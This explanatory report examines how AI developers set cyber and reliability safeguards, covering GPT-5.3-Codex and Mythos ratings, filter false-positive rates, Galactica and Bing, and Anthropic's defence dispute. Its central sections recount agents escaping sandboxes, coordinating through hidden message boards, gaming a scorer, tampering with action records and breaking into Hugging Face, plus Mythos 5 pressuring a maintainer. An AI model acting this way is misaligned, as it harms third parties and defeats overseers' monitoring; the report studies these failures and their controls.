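OpenAI then did the same for cybersecurity. One of its tests uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company began planning as though each new model could reach its "High" threshold.

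In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. OpenAI used three tests, each linked to a skill that severe past attacks had required, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, so the tests could rule out a High rating but not confirm one.

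The table compares the model with its predecessor on two of OpenAI's tests and three kinds of challenge run by Irregular, an outside security lab.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking web applications consistently (OpenAI) | 87% | 90% |
| Multi-step attacks on simulated networks (OpenAI) | 53% | 80% |
| Network attacks (Irregular) | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 75% | 72% |
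| Evading detection (Irregular) | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex scored three percentage points higher on the test linked to consistency, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. It improved much more on simulated networks, though these had less noise and weaker defences than a well-protected real network. It also solved none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found it "materially similar" to the previous models and described its High rating as conservative.

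Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful with the wording. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who read only his post would have thought that OpenAI had established the ability. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised the more cautious reasoning in the system card, arguing that a developer who doesn't know that a model is below High should treat it as High.

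OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, recorded strikes against accounts, and asked people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. It also sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. According to Fortune, it delayed full access for software developers and offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

In about ten hours, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jailbreak that got past these protections on most of the prohibited cyber requests OpenAI supplied, if AISI could retry each request up to 200 times.

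The filters also caught people who were doing nothing wrong. OpenAI warned that security professionals might be affected while it adjusted them. In a thread on its community forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained of "false triggers" that removed access until people verified their identity. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user posted a log from February 12 that showed an answer from GPT-5.2, and said the switch had happened without notice. Other users attributed some of the wrongful flags to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed. These complaints don't show how many people were affected, but they do show a harm beyond slower or weaker answers. Someone who doesn't know that the model has changed may blame their own work, or pay for a service they aren't getting. OpenAI later planned to add notifications.

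### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much more direct evidence when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It reported that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and develop ways to exploit them, with little human direction. The model solved all 35 challenges in one set of security tests on every attempt. In another, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

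In one test, Mythos Preview reliably turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which Opus 4.6 had done only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still outperformed earlier models when Anthropic removed those flaws. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other defences, so success did not mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

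Outside testers also found a large improvement. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no earlier frontier model had completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued progress on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

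Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations that maintain important software use the model only for cybersecurity. It monitored these partners but did not block their requests, because defenders also need to develop exploits to check whether a flaw is real. Anthropic stated that its safety framework, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, had not required the restriction.

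Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 had the ability, but it had already watched Mythos Preview find and exploit flaws. It restricted access to Mythos Preview as a precaution, because it didn't know how much attackers would gain if everyone had access, or whether defenders would gain more.

Early signs in training suggested that the model was very capable, so Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use. It had never run such a check before, and it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems.

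### What Epoch AI found

By June, there was enough public evidence for a review. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished two abilities that much of the argument had treated as one. An attacker needs both to find a vulnerability, a weakness in a program, and to develop an exploit, a way to use that weakness, such as an input that lets the attacker run their own commands.

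For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch found that people who had reported the two models to be about equal had often relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview or on nearly saturated benchmarks.

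The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could come from a much better model or from more searching. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and the same software, and count the flaws it found.

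The closest thing to such a comparison was a test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. This was an unusually hard test because curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so the result is little evidence about how the model would do on software that nobody has examined carefully.

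Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which flaws mattered and raising fewer false alarms. Those improvements can still save a security team a lot of work. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Cisco executive gave a similar assessment, but another user said the model found more with weaker prompts, which lowers the barrier for unskilled attackers as well as for defenders. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early adopters still needed people to direct the models and check their findings.

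### From restricted access to a weaker substitute

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted while it worked on safeguards for a wider release. On June 9, 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Fable 5's safeguards hand some requests to a weaker model rather than relying only on refusals.

If a filter wrongly blocks a programmer's question, the programmer gets nothing. If it sends the question to a weaker model instead, the programmer may still get a good enough answer, so the developer can set the filter to catch more doubtful requests. The benefit depends on the gap between the two models. If the weaker model is nearly as good at attacks, handing requests over gives little protection. If it is much worse, a defender with a difficult problem is hardly better off than with a refusal. The experience of GPT-5.3-Codex's users had also shown how important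 it is to tell people when a switch happens.

### What it costs to overestimate a model

Developers have published few figures for how often safeguards block legitimate work. OpenAI reported the precision of the part of GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor that makes the final judgement, meaning the share of flagged items that belonged in the prohibited or high-risk categories. Precision was 37.1% for users' prompts and 24.1% for the model's replies, so about five in eight flagged prompts and three in four flagged replies were false alarms. But OpenAI had filled this test with borderline cases and past jailbreaks, so the figures don't show how often the monitor is wrong in ordinary use.

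In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that, on real traffic, a prototype of its filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. A year later, the company reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for an improved version, also on real traffic. This supports the METR post's argument that developers who start early have time to make their safeguards less disruptive.

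Even a low error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous and a filter catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest, it stops about 3,800 harmless requests, and only 2.3% of what it blocks is dangerous. If it wrongly blocks 0.05%, it stops about 500, and the dangerous share rises to about 15%. The wrongly blocked requests come disproportionately from people such as virologists, who run into the filter every day, while most users may never encounter it.

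False alarms can weaken security too. OpenAI listed them among the remaining risks for GPT-5.3-Codex, because reviewers sorting through many innocent cases may take longer to find a real attacker.

When a developer restricts a whole model, the main drawback is delay. In Epoch AI's review, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into its systems) in under three weeks. Organisations outside Project Glasswing had to wait two months for Fable 5, and even then some of their requests might go to a weaker model. The delay may have kept the same ability from attackers while the most widely used software was being repaired, but if Anthropic overestimated the danger, these defenders lost that time for nothing.

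Restricting access also lets a company decide who benefits. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by IAPS, a policy institute that wanted governments to treat the risk as urgent, describes a programme limited to "a few major technology companies". Anthropic also included open-source partners, but it chose those too. A small hospital that runs old software may need protection more than a large technology company does, yet be less likely to be selected. The hospital benefits if a partner fixes software it uses, but there may be nobody in the programme checking the hospital's own systems.

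The damage to public trust is harder to measure. Someone who remembers the warnings about GPT-2 may take a warning about Mythos less seriously, even though the evidence for the later warning was far stronger. A developer makes this problem worse if it says a model has an ability when it only means that it can't rule the ability out. If no disaster follows, people may conclude that the developer was wrong about something it had never established.

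### Are warnings a form of marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers that it is very powerful. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by Marcus, quotes a sceptic who thought the Mythos announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that Anthropic was describing a powerful model others couldn't evaluate. The sceptic also wanted to know how much people had helped the model find the flaws. Other critics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos on several tests, without causing a catastrophe.

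Anthropic's defenders can cite outside evidence. AISI tested the model, and Epoch explained in its review why the comparison with GPT-5.5 had been misleading. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin defended an alarming video he had made about the model, but put the odds that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50". Marcus himself argued that an AI can cause harm without matching human intelligence in general.

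The sales Anthropic gave up by restricting its best model are also weaker evidence against a marketing motive than they seem. Axios reported that companies and governments around the world were clamouring for access, so the restriction may have increased demand for later models. Giving up revenue for two months is consistent with both sincere worry and a good launch campaign.

Anthropic may have enjoyed the publicity and still been right about the danger. Epoch's findings support Anthropic's claim of a leap in developing exploits, but leave its claim about finding flaws uncertain. That is more support than one would expect if the warning were pure marketing. Much of the confusion came from tests of an earlier version of the model, so a company that issues such a warning should let outsiders test the final version.

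### A safeguard that worked and one that nobody needed

If a developer adds a safeguard and no disaster follows, the safeguard may have prevented one, or the model may never have been able to cause one. When disasters are rare, even a long period without one hardly helps to distinguish between these explanations.

The biology experts' estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey can illustrate this. Suppose that the annual risk of a large epidemic is 0.3% in a world without a dangerous AI ability and 1.5% in a world with one, and that someone thinks each world equally likely. After a year with no epidemic and no new safeguards, the chance that the ability exists becomes

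0.985 / (0.985 + 0.997) ≈ 49.7%

The quiet year has moved the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. If safeguards reduced the higher risk to 0.4%, as the experts thought possible, the estimate would barely move. Cyberattacks are common enough that changes in their number are more informative, but better defences, more spending and new rival models also affect that number.

Testing the model without its safeguards is more useful. Hong and colleagues did this in the laboratory trial, using models from the period when Anthropic and OpenAI adopted biology safeguards for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Their result suggests that those safeguards came before most novices could gain much from the models, but it can't rule out a large benefit for the few who were most capable or persistent. Leaving the safeguards on could have made the models look less capable than they were. In one of OpenAI's biology tests,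 GPT-5.2 refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions, which made it look less knowledgeable than similar models. OpenAI counts such answers as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Removing a safeguard can also provide evidence of whether it was needed. When OpenAI published all of GPT-2, a sharp rise in misuse would have made its earlier caution look justified. A developer could take less risk by relaxing a filter for a random group of vetted users and comparing their use of the model with that of other vetted users. This would mainly measure how much legitimate work the filter had been blocking, because vetted users are not the people it is meant to stop.

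To find out whether the filter had stopped real harm, the developer could take a random sample of blocked requests and have experts judge how many came from people with dangerous aims. It could then run those requests on an unfiltered copy of the model in a secure setting and ask the experts whether the answers would have given those people anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

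## Assumptions about containment and the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Testing a model with its safeguards off is only safe if something else keeps the model away from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off their usual protections and was relying on containment instead. The containment failed, and the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

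OpenAI says its barriers matched its understanding of the danger at the time. If so, the company underestimated its models and protected itself too little. But some of its staff had seen warning signs for weeks, so underestimating the models can't be the whole explanation.

### The test and its barriers

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must attack a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work, as it usually does when testing hacking ability. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the models were hacking because OpenAI had told them to, not because they had chosen that goal. However, they went on to attack a target they had not been assigned.

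Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. Because many tasks need extra software, agents could install it from a package service, an internal store of ready-made components that was connected to the internet. In its technical report, published on August 26, OpenAI describes these controls as a balance between security and usefulness that reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time".

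OpenAI also had monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning and actions and flagged signs of misbehaviour. It had concentrated them on internal coding agents and its main training runs. OpenAI said it had considered these the riskiest uses because they can combine a capable model with tools and access to sensitive systems. The monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests, so OpenAI's belief about where the danger lay directly affected where it used a safeguard. Cost probably mattered too, since OpenAI would not have needed to choose if monitoring were free.

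### From the first note to the attack

The trouble began two months before the attack, during training.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | An agent left a note in the package service asking others for a missing file. More agents began leaving notes, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through the service | Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
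| June 26–27 | Agents running ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy use by agents crashed the service | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents got back onto the internet, set up a new message board and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
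| July 16–21 | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI received an alert on July 19, linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21 |

OpenAI's security tools did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on July 19 concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and staff linked those agents to the Hugging Face attack a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

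OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the protections included in the version already available to the public.

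The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. They warned that it made errors and often uncritically adopted the agents' point of view. The investigators' counts are probably more reliable than their impressions of what the agents were trying to do.

### What OpenAI assumed the agents would not do

The sandboxes would work only if agents stayed apart, failed to find new flaws in the software around them, and gave up on tasks they could not do.

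Agents with different tasks were supposed to have no contact, but they shared a package service that let users see each other's activity, so an agent could leave a message by creating a file or folder. OpenAI had also been training models to divide work among several agents with an approved tool, and it believes they carried this behaviour over to situations without one. Within a few hours of the first message on the main July board, more than 50 agents were posting. Some risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the others. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

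The assumption about unknown flaws is harder to understand. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models find and exploit flaws, so it couldn't know whether the test was safe to run until it had the results.

The number of agents also made a small risk much larger. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out. Someone who watched a single agent would almost certainly see nothing. With 20,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one gets out is

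1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

If agents share a message board, the first to escape can tell hundreds of others how it got out, whereas probably only one or two would escape if they couldn't communicate.

OpenAI had also not planned for agents that kept trying. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get. The longer the agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the board.

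The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. OpenAI's version made no such check. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flags without doing the tasks, and they could have got full marks by submitting them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI put more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because many of these agents already had them.

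### Did OpenAI underestimate its models?

When OpenAI wrote in August about its "understanding of the threat at the time", it had an interest in presenting the failure as hard to foresee. Its earlier statements make that difficult to accept in full. It had treated its models as "High" in cybersecurity since February, and had warned in its 2025 framework that autonomous models with strong hacking skills might get past sandboxes. OpenAI had therefore already said publicly that its models had, or might have, much of the ability that defeated the sandbox. The people who designed the sandbox may have had an older view of the models, or may have found better isolation too inconvenient.

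Poor communication explains part of what happened next. The team that saw the message board in late May had evidence that agents were not staying apart or offline. On June 27, the on-call staff also recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board. Yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the company's technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

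Critics are harsher on OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, Mowshowitz argues that on several occasions an OpenAI team saw the message board and decided not to interfere, stop work or tell anyone senior. OpenAI's report supports this for June, when staff considered stopping the test and advised against it. For May, it says that a team observed the activity, but not whether anyone decided to let it continue.

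By July 5, the people leading the response also knew that agents had taken over the package service, and they soon reported the previously unknown flaw to its developer. They fixed the flaw, removed the shared login and restarted the tests within two days. This was a reasonable way to deal with a bug but a poor way to deal with agents that look for bugs, because they were still free to find another, and they did so on July 8. Mowshowitz adds in *What Happened* that OpenAI kept training models that had already trained with the message board available. OpenAI later said in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a problem of models using forbidden methods on hard tasks.

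Some of the security was weak by ordinary standards, whatever anyone believed about AI. Many workloads had shared one login, and on July 19 agents exploited a publicly known flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed on its machines, as a human intruder might have done.

Training contributed too. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The company described the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

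Underestimation of the agents is a good explanation for how OpenAI set up the tests and why it left them unmonitored. It is a weaker explanation for what happened after June 27, when staff had an alert and let the test continue. From then on, poor communication and too narrow a reading of the evidence mattered more. The faulty training made the agents more likely to attack, but it doesn't excuse the barriers' failure, because containment is supposed to hold even when a model tries to get out.

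These judgements depend almost entirely on OpenAI's account of who knew what. OpenAI and the outside investigators had agreed that the independent report would not cover the company's own investigation, its safeguards or the earlier incidents in training.

### What OpenAI changed

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored these uses one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping, and that the leading companies all now preferred the milder word "pacing".

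OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running a model rather than training it) that OpenAI monitors. If a company monitored a quarter of its inference, it would need about 5% more computing power for inference overall.

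OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective reviews, so they may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before. Staff also received an alert two weeks before the attack, but it made no difference because they let the test continue.

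To address the second problem, OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the on-call staff didn't think they had seen enough to justify stopping the activity, but under the new rule they would have had to establish that the alert was false to let it continue. OpenAI is also training its models to report when a task is broken or impossible, so that an agent has an acceptable way to stop.

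Most of these changes came from OpenAI's experience of what such models would do and from public pressure to respond, rather than from a new capability rating. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated "High" both before and after the attack, but OpenAI now monitors it in tests where it previously did not. Legal duties were probably a smaller factor. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

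### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

Astra provides better evidence about capability beliefs because OpenAI changed its view of that model on a known date. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests in the preceding days, the company could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools, including during everyday internal use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the new rules covered only training and tests. Since the attack had already happened, the changed view of Astra is the most likely reason for its extra monitoring.

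Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI began applying stronger safeguards before confirming the Critical rating.

The confirmation came on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

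OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and warned other users that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

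OpenAI also based a test on the incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting targets nearby that an agent could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get at those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test closely resembles an incident that OpenAI had spent weeks training its models not to repeat. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

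OpenAI repeatedly said that Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which is true of the model it was preparing to release. But one of the models that broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19 came from the same family as Astra and differed in its final training. If that difference explains why the models behaved differently, Astra's safety depends on whether its final training still works in situations that OpenAI has not tested.

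### Monitoring and the need to write things down

OpenAI's new monitors depend on another assumed limit. They are most useful if a model must write out its plans in a form that people or other models can follow. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that today's models have to do this on hard enough tasks, because a model can do only so much computation before it produces the next token, so a long series of steps has to pass through the text. They also called this opportunity for oversight fragile, because further training could make the text less readable and new designs might let models reason without writing anything.

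Evidence from the break-in mostly supports the first part of their argument. The agents wrote openly about cheating and attacking a third party, and one called their actions "arguably unauthorized". Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small experiments. The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read that too.

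The same finding is also worrying, because the agents tried to falsify the part of the record that they expected someone to check. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents left their reasoning alone, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. If OpenAI monitors reasoning everywhere, models may learn that somebody reads it, from public documents if not from training.

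Relying on readable reasoning is a kind of inability argument, since it assumes that a model cannot plan a complicated attack without writing the plan down. But next year's models may need only a few lines of reasoning for a task that now takes pages. The detectors that check a model's internal activity give OpenAI some protection against this, since they don't depend on written reasoning.

### Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute

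In another incident that July, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. The model had internet access, so it did not need to break out. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

OpenAI had wrongly assumed that its agents could not escape. The institute had allowed Mythos 5 to reach the outside world, so safety depended on how the model would behave there. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Attacks did not become less frequent, although when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Some of OpenAI's agents had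 also recognised that they were doing something wrong and gone ahead. In both cases, a tester who only asked the model about right and wrong would have got a misleadingly good answer.

In August, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The institute's test doesn't refute this, because the cyber safeguards were off. OpenAI similarly says its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Both companies may be right about the models their customers use, but these safeguards don't help in tests that have to run without them.

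The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour would improve in real use. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It later raised its estimate of the alignment risk from its models from "very low" to "low", though those labels don't show how large the change was. Anthropic argues that its models are safe partly because they are unlikely to have harmful tendencies, so a higher risk estimate means it has to rely more on monitoring and containment.

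## Safeguards built because models make mistakes

OpenAI needed containment because its models could do too much, but developers also build safeguards because they expect a model to make mistakes. A company that thinks its model is unreliable may require a person to approve its output, limit it to a few narrow uses, warn users about errors, or hold back a product.

### Galactica and the Bing chat limit

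In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work, with a public web demo. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, Meta said the model could summarise papers, solve maths problems and write scientific code. Users soon found that it produced false and biased text in the style of real science. Meta took the demo down after three days.

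In its announcement, reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and said the demo was on pause "for now". It did not mention errors. In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) attributed the withdrawal to the model's tendency to invent things or its disappointing performance, but embarrassment may have mattered as much. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained about the public's reaction.

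Pausing the Galactica demo makes more sense as a response to mistakes than to misuse. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the model's code, so someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could have carried on. Meta had removed only the demo, which was the easiest way to use the model. Casual readers were the most likely to use it and the least able to check its output. Meta's main intended users, according to Meta AI's *galactica 120b* (2022), were researchers studying language models, who would expect errors.

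Microsoft was more explicit about its reasons three months later. Early users of its new Bing chatbot had reported strange and emotional replies, and a New York Times columnist wrote that one conversation had left him unable to sleep. Microsoft said, in a statement quoted by GeekWire, that such replies tended to come in sessions of 15 or more questions. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, the company identified two causes: a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

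On February 17, 2023, Microsoft limited each Bing chat session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context. Microsoft had seen problems in sessions three times that long. It said in *The new Bing & Edge* that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so few users lost much because of the limits.

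The limit closely matched the stated belief, though the bad publicity probably affected how quickly Microsoft acted. The limit did not prevent false statements in the first reply.

### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

In 2026 a claim about reliability led to a much bigger dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department (which the administration calls the Department of War). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the department to use Claude for purposes that included offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

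This restriction was only a promise in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

In autumn 2025, the Department of War told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, including one on fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, defined these as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that current frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them and that using them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

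Amodei worried about mass surveillance because the technology works. He wrote that AI could combine scattered records, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. Better models would therefore strengthen the case against mass surveillance, even though they would weaken the case against autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's arguments against the two uses overlapped a little. It told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, which is a concern about reliability. Amodei had warned in a January essay that both uses could lead to "AI-enabled totalitarianism", a danger that would remain even if the weapons worked perfectly. Anthropic also said that dropping the restrictions would erode its founding purpose. It might therefore have objected even to perfectly reliable weapons,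 although reliability was the main reason it gave for opposing their use.

### The government's reply

On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

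Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

This mainly answered the question of who should decide. It did not address Amodei's claim about reliability, since a lawful weapon can still hit the wrong people. The department also had a practical complaint. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which a commander under attack could hardly rely on.

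Michael made his own reliability argument in the memo that justified the label, writing that Claude could "degrade" as Anthropic introduced new data and that Anthropic might disable or alter it in the middle of an operation. In its August ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for this. Once the department has installed a model, it does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

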